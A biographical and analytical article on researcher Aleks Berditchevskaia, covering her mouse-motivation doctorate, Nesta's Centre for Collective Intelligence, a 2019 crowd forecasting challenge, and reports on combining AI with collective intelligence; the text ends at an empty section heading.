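# Aleks Berditchevskaia: from neuroscience to collective intelligence research at Nesta

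## Training, posts and collaborators

Aleks (Aleksandra) Berditchevskaia is a researcher based in Britain who studies how groups of people, often working with artificial intelligence, can solve problems together. She trained as a neuroscientist, then worked in science policy and in citizen science, in which members of the public collect data, analyse it or help set the research questions. She now works for Nesta, a UK innovation foundation, which in November 2026 listed her as insights and engagement lead at its Centre for Collective Intelligence.

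Collective intelligence is the greater capacity people gain when they work together, often with technology, to bring more information, ideas and insight to a problem. The practice is much older than computers, as thousands of volunteers sent in words and meanings for the first Oxford English Dictionary. More recently, volunteers have searched images for new galaxies and counted penguins for scientists. At Nesta, Berditchevskaia studies what AI can add to such groups and how the public can contribute to making AI.

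### Doctorate and first policy post

Imperial College London awarded Berditchevskaia her PhD in March 2015 and issued her thesis, *Electrophysiological And Behavioural Correlates Of Motivation And Choice*, that October. The thesis examined how an animal's motivation alters its performance on a task that many laboratories use. She trained thirsty mice to lick for water when they saw one visual stimulus and to hold back for another, and she recorded the activity of cells in their primary visual cortex. Simon Schultz supervised the thesis in the Department of Bioengineering, and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a British public body, funded it.

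Nesta describes Berditchevskaia's degree as a PhD in neuroscience. An early profile on the robotics news site Robohub, *Aleks Berditchevskaia*, calls it neurophysiology, the branch of neuroscience that studies how nerve cells work, often by recording their electrical signals. Both labels are consistent with Imperial's record, since bioengineering was the department and neuroscience the field. Her thesis involved more than recording electrical signals. She wrote that she wanted to bring the older literature of behavioural psychology into modern neuroscience, at a time when many neurophysiologists were turning to experiments on rodents that perform a task with their heads held still.

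By December 2015 she had moved to the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, where she worked in the Science Policy Centre's new and emerging technologies team. The Society was starting a project on machine learning. On 23 December she publicised its call for evidence in a Robohub post, *UK Royal Society wants to hear your thoughts on machine learning* (2015), which gave readers until 3 January to reply. The project was to cover applications already in use and those five to ten years off, and to include a public dialogue exercise so that the views of people outside research and industry would inform policy.

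The post inviting evidence is her only documented part in the project. A core group of experts had set the project's scope over the summer of 2015, and the Society put a working group in charge, so the post is no reason to credit her with the working group's later conclusions.

She gives no reason for leaving the laboratory in the Robohub post or in the commentary she published two years later, and her biographies go straight from her doctorate to her policy work.

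### Citizen science and the 2017 commentary

In 2017 Berditchevskaia was working for Tekiu Ltd, a "knowledge transfer" company that helped groups exchange ideas, skills and expertise they would not otherwise share. Tekiu took mixed delegations abroad to meet their counterparts and see how they approached a policy topic. She worked on Doing It Together Science, a project funded by the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme to raise awareness of citizen science across Europe.

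Berditchevskaia and Cindy Regalado of University College London convened a panel on "the changing face of expertise" at the 2017 Science in Public conference in Sheffield. The five speakers came from do-it-yourself biology, environmental regulation, science policy, academia and science communication. The two organisers and one of the speakers, the biologist turned science communicator Stephan van Duin, wrote a commentary based on the panel for the *Journal of Science Communication*. It is the fullest statement of Berditchevskaia's views from before she joined Nesta.

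Berditchevskaia, Regalado and van Duin (2017), in *The changing face of expertise and the need for knowledge transfer*, discussed the growing public suspicion of experts. They criticised the deficit model of public engagement, which assumes that people who disagree with experts lack information and will change their minds once educated. Following Brian Wynne, a scholar of public attitudes to science, they objected that the model takes the definition of science for granted and leaves the public no room to help direct research. They argued that this exclusion itself causes distrust, because new technology seems inevitable to people who have had no say in it. Those people become frustrated, especially when the issue affects them personally, as it does parents of children with autism. If they are right, more one-way teaching will not remove the distrust and may well increase it.

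They proposed a two-way exchange, with trained go-betweens to help each side understand the other. They wanted institutions to accept that community organisers and amateur observers, as well as experts, may have useful knowledge. They also thought that scientists should speak in public more, but that it was unfair to expect all of them to be good at it, and that professional communicators could help by showing the people behind the institutions.

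They argue mostly from examples. Public Lab, an American network, develops cheap methods for communities to monitor their own environment. The Waag Society in Amsterdam gives people access to biological techniques, and has them discuss the ethics of the gene-editing tool CRISPR before they use it. Scotland's environmental regulator checks its models against rain-gauge readings from a network that includes amateur observers. It has also worked with the whisky industry on sustainability, by appealing to costs and to what customers think.

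These cases are good evidence that institutions can gain from dealing with people outside them. They are weaker evidence on trust, the commentary's main subject, because the authors report no measurements of trust before and after such an exchange. The whisky example arguably does not belong with the rest, because a regulator that picks the arguments an industry will accept is practising skilful persuasion, which is compatible with the deficit model.

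Berditchevskaia and colleagues list two further causes of distrust: confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and overrating one's own knowledge. Neither comes from exclusion, so a friendlier conversation could leave both unchanged. The researchers put their hope in shared practical work with local or personal relevance, which they thought could build empathy and respect for other viewpoints. They wrote that this step "seems" necessary, and the evidence did not support a much stronger claim.

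Her later work at Nesta on participatory AI shows the same preference for involving people early. In this approach, the people who will use or be affected by an AI system help design and develop it.

### Nesta and its Centre

Nesta describes itself as a research and innovation foundation that designs, tests and scales solutions to social problems. Its main programmes concern early childhood, health and sustainability. Its two specialised units are BIT, which applies research on human behaviour for governments, charities and companies, and Challenge Works, which runs innovation prizes.

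Nesta launched the Centre for Collective Intelligence Design on 17 September 2018, at an event it ran with Sage Publishing. A designer who attended described the day in *Nesta launch The Centre for Collective Intelligence Design*, written for Bromford Lab, the innovation team of an English housing association. The centre's founding idea was to combine human and machine intelligence to make better use of what people collectively know. Researchers, practitioners and designers discussed the state of the field, and one workshop began drafting design principles for it. Participants also discussed a limit on the use of volunteers. People enjoy looking through pictures for galaxies, but studies suggest that they become uneasy, and take part less, when the stakes are as high as spotting cancer cells.

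The Centre takes its name from collective intelligence design, Nesta's term for working out an answer to a particular problem by combining a varied mix of people with digital tools and new kinds of data. Its staff therefore includes software developers and product designers as well as researchers.

Berditchevskaia's biographies don't give the date she joined Nesta. She was at Tekiu when the 2017 commentary appeared, and in 2019 she designed and ran a crowd forecasting challenge for Nesta, which combined many people's probability estimates of future events. She must therefore have joined between the two, but it is uncertain whether she was there for the Centre's launch.

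The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics and researchers, listed Berditchevskaia as a principal researcher at Nesta in May 2024. IGPP's *Aleks Berditchevskaia*, a speaker biography for a public-sector technology conference on 19 March 2025, gives the same title in its heading but calls her the Centre's research lead in the text. "Research lead" probably describes her duties rather than a separate post, since Nesta still listed her as principal researcher in May 2025. IGPP reused the biography for a local government conference on 22 October 2025. She became insights and engagement lead at some point in the following thirteen months.

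Over roughly the same period, the Centre gradually dropped "Design" from its name. The conference organisers were using the shorter form in March 2025, but Nesta still used the longer one on its team page that May, and both forms were in use on its website in November 2026. Nesta also changed its description of the Centre's purpose. In May 2025 it wrote of helping communities use technology to act on the problems that matter to them. By October 2026 it put public engagement first, and offered public bodies and charities digital tools and organised deliberation for consulting citizens. Berditchevskaia's new title fits that emphasis, although Nesta has not explained the change.

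The Centre was still active in late 2026. Nesta listed among the Centre's work a study for the Electoral Commission, the UK's elections regulator, on whether new party funding rules could rebuild trust in politics. It also listed a method for assessing whether the public accepts a given AI tool, which the Centre developed with the government's Incubator for AI. Zeitgeist, the Centre's online deliberation platform, has hosted discussions on subjects from climate adaptation to AI assurance.

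### Kathy Peach and Peter Baeck

Two people directed the Centre for most of the period in which Berditchevskaia's work there is documented. One was Kathy Peach, its co-founder, who had been head of innovation and foresight at Bond, the British network of development organisations, and had held senior posts at the disability charity Scope and the volunteering agency VSO. An earlier biography, Bond's *Kathy Peach*, lists her as co-head of the Centre, and later ones list her as director. According to Nesta, she leads the partnerships with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and oversees a grants programme that has supported 30 experiments around the world. She was still director in December 2025, when Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, quoted her on the need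 for public support, and Nesta gave her the same title in July 2026.

Before he established the Centre, Peter Baeck led Nesta's research on crowdfunding, peer-to-peer lending and digital social innovation (the use of digital technology for social ends). Nesta credits him with overseeing projects at the Centre on citizen engagement in smart cities, digital tools for democracy, and citizen science on climate change. His remit also included HACID, a project on how AI can support collective decisions in medical diagnosis and climate adaptation. His profile still named him as a director in November 2025.

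Berditchevskaia was lead author of *The Future of Minds and Machines* (2020), a report she wrote with Baeck on combining human and machine intelligence. Her work with Peach is more extensive and tends to focus on international development. Peach was lead author and Berditchevskaia a co-author of the *Collective Intelligence Design Playbook*, a toolkit for setting up collective intelligence projects. Peach, Berditchevskaia and colleagues (2021) then wrote a report with UNDP's Accelerator Labs, a network that looks for local innovations in 115 countries. Berditchevskaia was first author of *Untapped: Collective Intelligence for Climate Action*, followed by her Nesta colleague Alex Albert, Peach, Gina Lucarelli and Alberto Cottica. Riedl and De Cremer (2025) included a piece adapted from it in *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence*.

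### The AI for Collective Intelligence Hub

Nesta also takes part in the AI for Collective Intelligence (AI4CI) Hub, a research programme that joins seven universities from all four UK nations with more than forty partners in government, business and the charity sector. The Hub's *Stakeholder partners* lists Nesta as one of five core partners. The Hub is one of nine AI research hubs that the government funded with about £100 million in total. Its *About the Hub* lists five areas of application: healthcare, finance, the environment, pandemics and cities.

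Berditchevskaia's own documented connection with the Hub is through her writing. In *Artificial Intelligence for Collective Intelligence*, Bullock, Ajmeri and colleagues (2024) presented the Hub's research strategy as a response to her 2020 report with Baeck, which had called for a funder to put £10 million into the field. This is clear evidence that the report influenced the researchers who wrote the strategy, but not that it persuaded the government to fund it. Bullock and colleagues attribute public investment in AI in those years to a much broader belief that the technology could transform society.

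The Hub and Nesta define collective intelligence somewhat differently. Bullock and colleagues define it as connected communities of people, devices, data and software that sense and interact in real time to achieve good outcomes at several scales. This definition counts devices and software as members of the collective, whereas Nesta treats them as aids to a group of people. Its real-time requirement would also exclude the volunteers who posted their words to the Oxford dictionary. The narrower definition suits a programme concerned with epidemics and stock-market crashes. Much of what Berditchevskaia has studied at Nesta happens more slowly, as people make forecasts, discuss a policy or help design a tool.

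## Experiments with mice and with a forecasting crowd

Berditchevskaia could check performance against a known answer in two of her studies. One, from her doctorate, tested how well mice told two patterns apart. In the other, at Nesta, thousands of volunteers forecast events in 2019, and the organisers compared their forecasts with what happened. The mouse study was a controlled experiment, but anyone could join or leave the forecasting challenge, which limits the conclusions it supports.

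### Thirsty mice and a visual task

In *Performance in a GO/NOGO perceptual task* (2016), Berditchevskaia, Cazé and Schultz trained fifteen thirsty mice to lick when they saw vertical stripes and to hold back when the stripes were horizontal. Each pattern appeared for up to two seconds, and licks in the first half-second did not count. After that, a lick at the vertical stripes earned a drop of water, and a lick at the horizontal ones brought a puff of air and a five-second delay. A session usually had between 100 and 300 trials. Neuroscientists like this "go/no-go" design because they can easily combine it with brain imaging. They often summarize a whole session with one average score.

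The score combines two rates. The hit rate is the share of vertical-stripe trials on which the mouse licks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of horizontal-stripe trials on which it licks by mistake. A mouse that licks at everything has a perfect hit rate, so the hit rate alone says little. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", compares the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

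Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. One mouse started a session with a hit rate of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.77, which give z-values of about 0.77 and 0.74 and a d′ close to zero. The mouse was licking often, but almost as often at the wrong stripes as at the right ones. Its d′ rose to 1.54 in the middle of the same session and 2.56 at the end, so it could tell the patterns apart.

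The other mice followed a similar course. The researchers divided each animal's session into thirds and averaged the results over the group:

| Part of session | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Middle third | 0.60 | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| Final third | 0.29 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Session average | | | 0.76 |

At first the mice licked in response to most of the stripes, vertical or horizontal. By the middle of the session they still licked for most of the vertical stripes but had largely stopped licking for the horizontal ones. By the end they had drunk their fill and missed 71% of their chances to get water, but they told the stripes apart as well as before. The average of 0.76 therefore understates how well they could tell them apart for two-thirds of the session.

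Berditchevskaia and colleagues attributed this mainly to the poor start. The averaging method probably matters too, because the mean of the three d′ values is 1.01, well above 0.76. Averaging the hit and false-alarm rates over the three thirds gives 0.55 and 0.28, which produce a d′ of only about 0.72. Combining periods when the mice were eager to lick with periods when they were not makes them seem worse at telling the stripes apart. The researchers recommended leaving out the early trials and tracking d′ through the session in a moving window.

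The timing of the licks suggested that the mice did badly at the start because they licked impulsively. First licks came in two clusters, one almost as soon as the pattern appeared and the other about half a second later. The researchers called the early licks impulsive and the later ones instrumental, meaning that the mouse was acting on what it had learned about the stripes. Impulsive first licks outnumbered instrumental ones by nearly three to one in the first third, but were in the minority by the last third.

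The team used simulations to test whether thirst could produce the whole pattern of behaviour. A standard learning model, the actor-critic, stores a value for licking at each pattern the mouse is shown. A higher value makes the simulated mouse more likely to lick, and each reward or penalty changes the value slightly. The team's version, the Motivated Actor-Critic, adds a thirst variable that biases those values and falls by a fixed amount each time the mouse gets water. They ran each model fifteen times and measured how far its hit and false-alarm rates were from those of the real mice, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for the worst possible. The model with thirst came within 0.15, while the one without it was 0.78 away.

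The improvement is large but unsurprising. The standard model predicts steady performance once the task is learned, so it was unlikely to match mice whose behaviour changed throughout the session. The new model included a variable designed to decline, and the researchers tested it on the same behaviour that had suggested it. The fit shows that falling thirst is enough to explain the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other things that change over an hour, such as alertness or familiarity with the apparatus. So the paper's claim that the modelling "strongly" supports a causal role for motivation is too strong.

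The team tested the thirst explanation more directly by letting a trained mouse drink freely for a minute or two before a session. Its d′ stayed between 1.90 and 2.01 throughout. The next day, when the mouse was thirsty again, its d′ started near zero, as described above. This is what we would expect if thirst caused the poor start, but the paper shows the comparison for only one mouse, which it calls typical, with the two conditions in a fixed order. Testing a group of mice in both orders would have given much stronger evidence. The drop in performance at the start of a session is the firmer result because it was based on all fifteen mice, though they were all young females of one laboratory strain.

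Berditchevskaia also reported in her thesis that activity in the mice's primary visual cortex varied with motivation and choice at particular moments in the task. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) later argued in *Slow or sudden* that an animal's performance can hide what it has learned, using the pattern of mice being over-eager early in a session and sated late in it.

### The 2019 forecasting challenge

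Averaging hid the ability of the mice, but it is supposed to make a crowd's forecasts more accurate. People make different mistakes, so some of the errors should cancel when their estimates are combined. Nesta wanted to know whether this "wisdom of crowds" would hold up during the unusual political uncertainty of 2019, when the UK was trying to leave the European Union with a divided parliament.

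Berditchevskaia, then a senior researcher, ran the challenge with the BBC features site BBC Future and the public forecasting platform Good Judgment Open. The platform came out of a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agency IARPA, in which crowds of volunteers sometimes beat intelligence officers. According to Nesta, more than 7,500 people made over 33,000 predictions on 19 questions. Eleven questions were about Brexit and its effects, and the rest ranged from measles cases to space flights. About 85% of the participants had never made this kind of forecast.

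Forecasters divided a probability of 100% among the possible answers to a question and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. They could see the crowd's current forecast and discuss it with one another. Good Judgment used a formula developed in its earlier experiments to combine the individual forecasts. This method is called a prediction poll, as opposed to a prediction market, where people bet. Its developers wrote in Scientific American that polls were more accurate than markets in the first large experiment to compare them.

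Letting people see the crowd's forecast helps information spread, but it also makes their errors less independent. Good Judgment Open compares each forecaster's score with everyone else's. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proved that under such a rule, someone who knows nothing about a question does at least as well by copying the average as by skipping the question. The paper also notes that competitors have a reason to withhold useful information, and that most forecasts on the platform include no comment.

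### How the Brier score works

The platform scores forecasts with the Brier score, which penalises the gap between the stated probabilities and the outcome. For one question with several possible answers,

Brier score = Σ (probability given to an answer − outcome for that answer)²

where the outcome is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. In the original form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, the score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong answer.

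For the December 2019 general election, for example, Good Judgment Open's *Will a political party gain an overall majority of seats* (2019) records a final forecast of 68% for a Conservative majority, 32% for no majority and 0% for the other two answers. The Conservatives won a majority, so the forecast scored (0.68 − 1)² + (0.32 − 0)² = 0.1024 + 0.1024, or about 0.20. An even split between those two answers would have scored 0.50. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* calculates that someone who is always 80% confident, and right 80% of the time, averages 0.32.

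An ordinary Brier score rewards people for stating what they really believe. The platform's version also depends on how long a question stays open, and Sempere and Lawsen showed that this can reward exaggeration. In their example an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now, and otherwise the question closes after a year with the answer "no". If the event happens, the question ends and the early forecast makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, those two weeks count for only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who says p for the first two weeks, and zero afterwards, expects a score of

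0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest when p is about 74%, although the true chance is 10%. Several of Nesta's questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, so they could have given people this incentive. It would affect early forecasts most, and the authors doubt that anyone exploits it deliberately.

### What the crowd got right and wrong

Nesta counted a question as right when the crowd had given the highest probability to the true answer. By that measure the crowd was right on 13 of the 19 questions, or 68%, including eight of the eleven on Brexit. Nine of those eleven appear here:

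| Question | Crowd's favourite at the close | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the UK's notice to leave the EU by 30 March? | Extension (83%) | Extension |
| Pound against the euro, 1 April | €1.10–1.20 (96%) | €1.17 |
| New prime minister before 1 July? | No (82%) | No |
| What happens first in the Brexit process by 1 November? | Further extension (36%) | Further extension |
| Does a party win a majority in the general election? | Conservative majority (67%) | Conservative majority |
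| New prime minister between October and the new year? | No (100%) | No |
| Pound against the euro, 1 November | €1.00–1.10 (41%) | €1.15 |
| Change in house prices, September | Between −1% and 1% (38%) | 1.4% |
| How many of ten marginal seats change party? | Five or six (39%) | Seven |

The other two questions were about party vote shares in the European Parliament elections in May, and the crowd picked the correct range for both. Its three wrong answers on Brexit were all to numerical questions, and each time the correct range was the next one up from the crowd's choice.

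The crowd did slightly worse on questions that weren't about Brexit, getting five of eight right. It thought no gene-edited babies would be born in 2019, but a pregnancy in China had gone to term. It expected McDonald's to announce a meatless burger in the United States, when the company was only testing one in Canada. For most of the year it expected Ebola to reach a country bordering the Democratic Republic of the Congo other than Uganda. Nesta suggested that distance was part of the problem, since most forecasters lived in the UK or the US and only three were in China. That is plausible, but the McDonald's mistake was about a market many of them knew well.

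Some of the published figures do not agree. Good Judgment Open's *Between 3 May 2019 and 1 November 2019, which of the following* (2019) gives the second Brexit extension a final probability of 55%, not 36%. The difference does not change the number of hits, but the Brier score would be about 0.28 with the higher figure and above 0.41 with the lower one. A week before the general election, Nesta's researchers wrote in The Conversation (2019) that the crowd had accurately forecast the pound's value on 1 November, but the final results list that forecast as a miss. Nesta scored the Ebola question more strictly than it needed to. "No" had become the favourite in the last days of December, so a rule that looked only at final forecasts would have given 14 hits.

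### How much nineteen questions can prove

Nesta wrote that beginners "managed to get it right 70% of the time". That figure is very uncertain because there were so few questions. A standard 95% interval around 13 out of 19 runs from about 46% to 85%, and even that assumes the questions were independent. Many were not, because the pound, the prime minister's future and the Brexit deadline all depended on the same negotiations. The 33,000 predictions don't reduce the uncertainty much, since there were only 19 outcomes to check them against.

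Counting hits also treats a hesitant forecast and a confident one alike. A more useful test is whether the crowd was right about as often as its probabilities implied. Nesta reported a final probability for the favourite answer on 17 of the questions. Those probabilities add up to a little over 11 expected hits, and the crowd had 12. All its final forecasts above 60% came true, and it missed only when it was unsure. This is the most encouraging result in the data, but the test is weak. Anywhere from about 8 to 15 hits would have been consistent with the same probabilities, and some final forecasts were easy by the time the question closed. The crowd had put the McDonald's burger at around 70% or higher until early December.

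It is harder to say whether the crowd did better than a simpler method. Seven questions were about whether a change would happen by a deadline: a crewed launch by SpaceX or Boeing, Donald Trump's impeachment, Mark Zuckerberg's departure from one of his posts at Facebook, a new prime minister (asked twice), the spread of Ebola and the McDonald's burger. None of these happened in time, so always predicting no change would have been right on all seven, while Nesta credits the crowd with five.

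In Nesta's *Brexit*, a report from halfway through the year, Peach and Berditchevskaia compared the crowd's forecasts for the European elections with those of Smarkets, a betting exchange. The crowd was closer on the Brexit Party, which won 30.74% of the vote. It had given the party a 17% chance of winning more than 35%, while Smarkets had given it 40%. Smarkets was closer on Change UK, a new pro-European party that won 3.31%, having put the chance of a share below 5% at 77%, compared with the crowd's 55%. These two results are weak evidence about which method is better.

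By mid-November, the crowd had settled on a Conservative majority in the general election, but other forecasters had also predicted one by polling day. The polling company YouGov's model pointed to a majority of more than 60 seats. *Citizen forecasting 2019* (Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck, 2019) predicted 360 Conservative seats, based on what poll respondents expected to happen rather than how they meant to vote. Nesta also had great difficulty recruiting experts to compete with the crowd, and suspected that they feared losing would damage their reputations.

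A similar challenge now would need to include AI. By May 2026, the best AI systems scored 67.9% on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* scale, while superforecasters, people chosen for their strong forecasting records, scored 70.6%. On this scale, always answering "fifty-fifty" scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%.

Nesta had planned an experiment within the challenge to find out whether the balance of men and women in a team affected its accuracy, but had to drop it because too few volunteers kept taking part for long enough. Interest rose and fell with media coverage. Women made up between 18% and 40% of forecasters, depending on the question, and there were fewer people aged 18 to 24 than the organisers wanted. Older participants answered seven or eight questions on average and commented more, while others took part intermittently.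 Any difference in accuracy between such groups could reflect which questions people chose and how often they updated their forecasts, as well as their forecasting skill.

Most of the organisers' advice follows from these difficulties. They recommended regular personal feedback, plain language in place of terms such as "Brier score", and backup analyses in case a more ambitious design fails. They also advised keeping questions short and topical, with few possible answers and an official source to settle them. For questions about whether something will happen by a deadline, they suggested closing the forecasting well before the answer is known, or ignoring the last part of the forecasting period, so that a crowd doesn't score well just because little time is left.

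## Reports and reviews on combining AI with collective intelligence

Much of Berditchevskaia's work at Nesta draws on projects that other people ran. She and her colleagues collected examples, interviewed experts, read the research and looked for patterns. These methods can show what people have tried and suggest why it worked, but the findings can't be checked against a known answer, as the results of the forecasting challenge could.

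### The Playbook and the UN's innovation labs

*Collective Intelligence Design Playbook*, by Peach, Berditchevskaia and Bass, sets out a procedure for teams in governments, charities and businesses to run a collective intelligence project. A team first decides whether it wants to understand a problem, find solutions, make a decision or learn from work already under way. It then goes through five stages and writes its answers on a one-page template. The playbook also includes a flowchart to rule out some teams, such as those that could ask recognised experts instead or that have no real freedom to change course.

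One of their worked examples is PetaBencana, an online flood map for Indonesian cities. They define the challenge by noting that floods in Jakarta disrupt traffic and close schools, and that residents and the disaster agency both need to know where the water is. The next stage is to gather data on the place, time and severity of each flood from Twitter posts and official records. Then the team has to mobilise people. Jakarta's residents already had a reason to take part, since they were using Twitter to warn one another. In the stage called "connect and interpret", the system looks for posts that contain *banjir*, the Indonesian word for flood, and tag the project's account. It automatically asks the sender for a photograph with its location attached, and combines the replies with official data on one map. The last stage is to create change. Residents can see the map, and the disaster agency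 is meant to use it to decide where to respond first, so the software has to fit the agency's procedures.

The example makes the stages clear but skips the hardest questions in the template. Peach and colleagues ask teams what biases their data might have, whether collecting it raises ethical problems, and how they will know if the project is making a difference, but answer none of these questions for Jakarta. A street could look dry on such a map because nobody there uses Twitter, and an agency that relied on the map alone might send help to the wrong districts. Peach and colleagues also filled in the template for a project that already existed, so the example doesn't show that the Playbook helps anyone design a better one.

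UNDP's Accelerator Labs supported the Playbook, and their staff applied its principles in their own projects. In a 2021 report on the Labs' experience, with Berditchevskaia as first author, Nesta found that the most successful projects had involved local organisations that already had some expertise or that the Labs had helped to understand the methods, so a toolkit alone was probably not enough.

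The main report from that partnership was Nesta's *Collective Intelligence for Sustainable Development* (2021), which Berditchevskaia wrote with Peach and three others. They mapped more than 277 cases against the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals. Their main finding was that organisations were already using collective intelligence for all 17, mostly in six ways, from documenting human rights abuses to monitoring the environment. The projects used AI mainly to process data faster. In one case, the UN refugee agency was trying to predict when people would cross a border, and learned from Somali refugees that families sell their goats before they leave, because goats struggle on long journeys. The agency added goat prices to its model. Few of the projects had linked their work to particular UN targets, so Berditchevskaia and her colleagues assigned the targets, and the map partly reflects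 their judgement.

### Five ways to combine people and AI

AI plays a much larger part in Nesta's *The Future of Minds and Machines*, which Berditchevskaia and Baeck published in March 2020. The LAMA Development and Cooperation Agency did extensive background research for the report. The team listed more than 150 collective intelligence projects that used AI, then analysed about 50 covering a range of methods and sectors. They also reviewed the literature and interviewed experts. Most of the projects used AI to sort large amounts of text or images. In a follow-up article, Nesta's *The research frontier*, Berditchevskaia and two colleagues complained of "not much variety or imagination" in how people were using AI.

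In the simplest arrangement, people or sensors supply data and a machine processes it. OneSoil, an app for farmers, uses satellite images to find field boundaries and estimate crop health. It adds readings of soil moisture and temperature from ground sensors, and farm workers can correct the software when it mislabels a crop.

People and machines can also take turns. The Early Warning Project ranks more than 160 countries by their risk of mass killing. Experts compared countries two at a time and chose the one in more danger. Their answers helped the project select 17 countries for a crowd to make forecasts about over a year. Meanwhile, statistical models estimated the risk from more than 30 variables, including population size and attitudes to civil liberties. The project updated its models only once a year, so the crowd could respond to news that the models did not yet reflect.

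People and AI more rarely worked on the same question at the same time. On the Swarm AI platform, members of a group choose from a fixed set of answers and can change their minds as they see what the others do. Algorithms trained on how groups behave, not on the subject under discussion, guide the group towards agreement. Berditchevskaia and Baeck report that a small group of radiologists made 33% fewer diagnostic errors with the platform than individually, and 22% fewer than an AI system working alone. They don't compare this with a simple vote among the same radiologists. Combining several opinions often reduces errors anyway, so it is unclear how much the software added.

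AI can also connect members of a group. Wefarm let small-scale farmers in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania ask each other for advice by text message, without an internet connection. Its software identified the subject of each question, in English or one of three African languages, and sent it to the farmer best placed to answer.

In the last arrangement, the group helps improve the AI. Volunteers for Common Voice, a project by the software organisation Mozilla, read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings to give developers free data for speech recognition in many languages and accents. By January 2020 they had recorded almost 2,500 hours in 29 languages, a quarter of what Berditchevskaia and Baeck said a single leading system might need.

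Berditchevskaia and her co-author argued that the public should help decide which problems AI should address and check how it behaves, as well as supply data. Their best example is CAT Lab at Cornell University, which designs experiments together with online communities. In one study on the discussion site Reddit, regularly reposting a forum's rules increased compliance by 8% and brought in more contributions from new users.

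These categories describe who does what and when, and some projects fit several. Riedl and De Cremer (2025), in *AI for collective intelligence*, instead grouped AI's contributions by function, according to whether they improve a group's memory, attention or reasoning. Berditchevskaia and Baeck had done something similar in a separate table that matches common difficulties, such as members who dominate a discussion, with types of AI that might help.

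### Risks and recommendations

Several of the report's warnings come from well-known failures. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from internet searches, but its model fitted past data too closely and was vulnerable to changes in how people searched. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay in 2016, and Twitter users taught it to make racist comments. Berditchevskaia and Baeck thought the developers had paid too little attention to how people would behave around their tools. They also warned that public bodies learning from people's data could slip into surveillance.

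They also give a less familiar warning, that automation can make volunteering less rewarding. Cochrane Crowd volunteers categorise medical research, and Snapshot Wisconsin volunteers identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras. Both projects used the volunteers' answers to train software, then gave it the simplest cases. The work went faster, but evaluations found that this could discourage volunteers by making their tasks too hard or too monotonous. It could also weaken other benefits of taking part, such as learning about science.

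Berditchevskaia and Baeck advised every team to begin and end by asking whether the project needs AI. They also thought that a simple model people can understand is often better than a slightly more accurate one they can't.

Their main recommendation to the UK government was to put collective intelligence "at the core of all AI policy". Among other things, they wanted central government to buy AI tools only from suppliers that could show they had used collective intelligence principles or methods. They asked for test sites where public bodies could try combining AI with public participation, especially in digital democracy, the environment and health. They told funders that the first to put £10 million into the field would have a lasting effect on the direction of AI. They also said researchers should publish their costs and feasibility studies.

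The cases support some of these proposals better than others. The authors had looked for information on costs and found very little, which is a good reason to ask for more. They don't estimate what £10 million would achieve, and argue for it mainly by contrasting it with the more than £1 billion the government had invested in its AI strategy. The purchasing rule doesn't fit well with their advice to choose methods that suit the task, since a department buying software to find duplicate invoices would gain little from consulting a crowd.

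### What the cases leave out

These reports don't show how often such projects fail, because the researchers were looking for inspiring examples and projects that close quietly are less likely to be included. Berditchevskaia and Baeck mention that at least seven attempts to create a collaborative online encyclopedia failed before Wikipedia succeeded. Someone collecting good examples would find Wikipedia and could conclude that volunteers can be relied on to write an encyclopedia, even though only one of at least eight attempts had succeeded.

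In the 2021 report, Nesta also describes a short-lived success, an online map that let people in Argentina follow the clean-up of a polluted river basin. The map led the responsible authority to publish data more promptly, but it was largely defunct once the funding ended.

The figures for individual projects also need care. The Playbook reports that Wefarm had more than one million users, who shared over 40,000 questions and answers a day. *The Future of Minds and Machines* reports almost two million users but the same daily figure. Either one of the numbers was out of date or the new members hardly used the service.

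The researchers again took cases from existing collections and a rapid literature review for *UNTAPPED*, a later UNDP report on climate action. This time they tested an early version of their findings on seven experts. This was a useful check on how they interpreted the cases, but it could reveal little about projects they hadn't found.

### Counting the research

Berditchevskaia and her Nesta colleague Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed academic publications on AI and collective intelligence without hand-picking cases. They gave early results in Nesta's *Is AI causing collective intelligence research to become less diverse?* (2020), and a journal article followed in 2022. For the early results, they searched Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 236 million documents, for papers from 2000 to 2020 with subject labels related to either field.

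They found 34,233 papers on collective intelligence without AI and 4,887 that combined the two, so about one in eight papers on collective intelligence involved AI. The comparison group contained 806,334 other AI papers, so the combined papers made up about 0.6% of the AI papers.

The combined field kept growing in the last five years of the period, while other collective intelligence research levelled off and then declined slightly. In the combined field, terms such as "human computation" became less common, while "crowdsourcing", "machine learning" and later "deep learning" became more common. Nesta took this as a sign that researchers were losing interest in people and machines working closely together, and were treating people more as a source of labelled data. The two fields also shared few outlets, with only one conference and one journal in the top 20 for all three groups of papers.

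The paper acknowledges that some records did not name a journal or conference, and that the database had no information on funding. Once a citizen science project started using AI, its papers could also move from the first group to the combined one, so part of the levelling-off may come from how the papers were sorted. It is also unsurprising that papers selected for their AI labels were mostly in computer science. The analysis is good evidence that the combined field was small and technical, but it can't answer the question in its title, because computer science could have taken up more of the field for reasons unrelated to AI.

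### Influence on a national research programme

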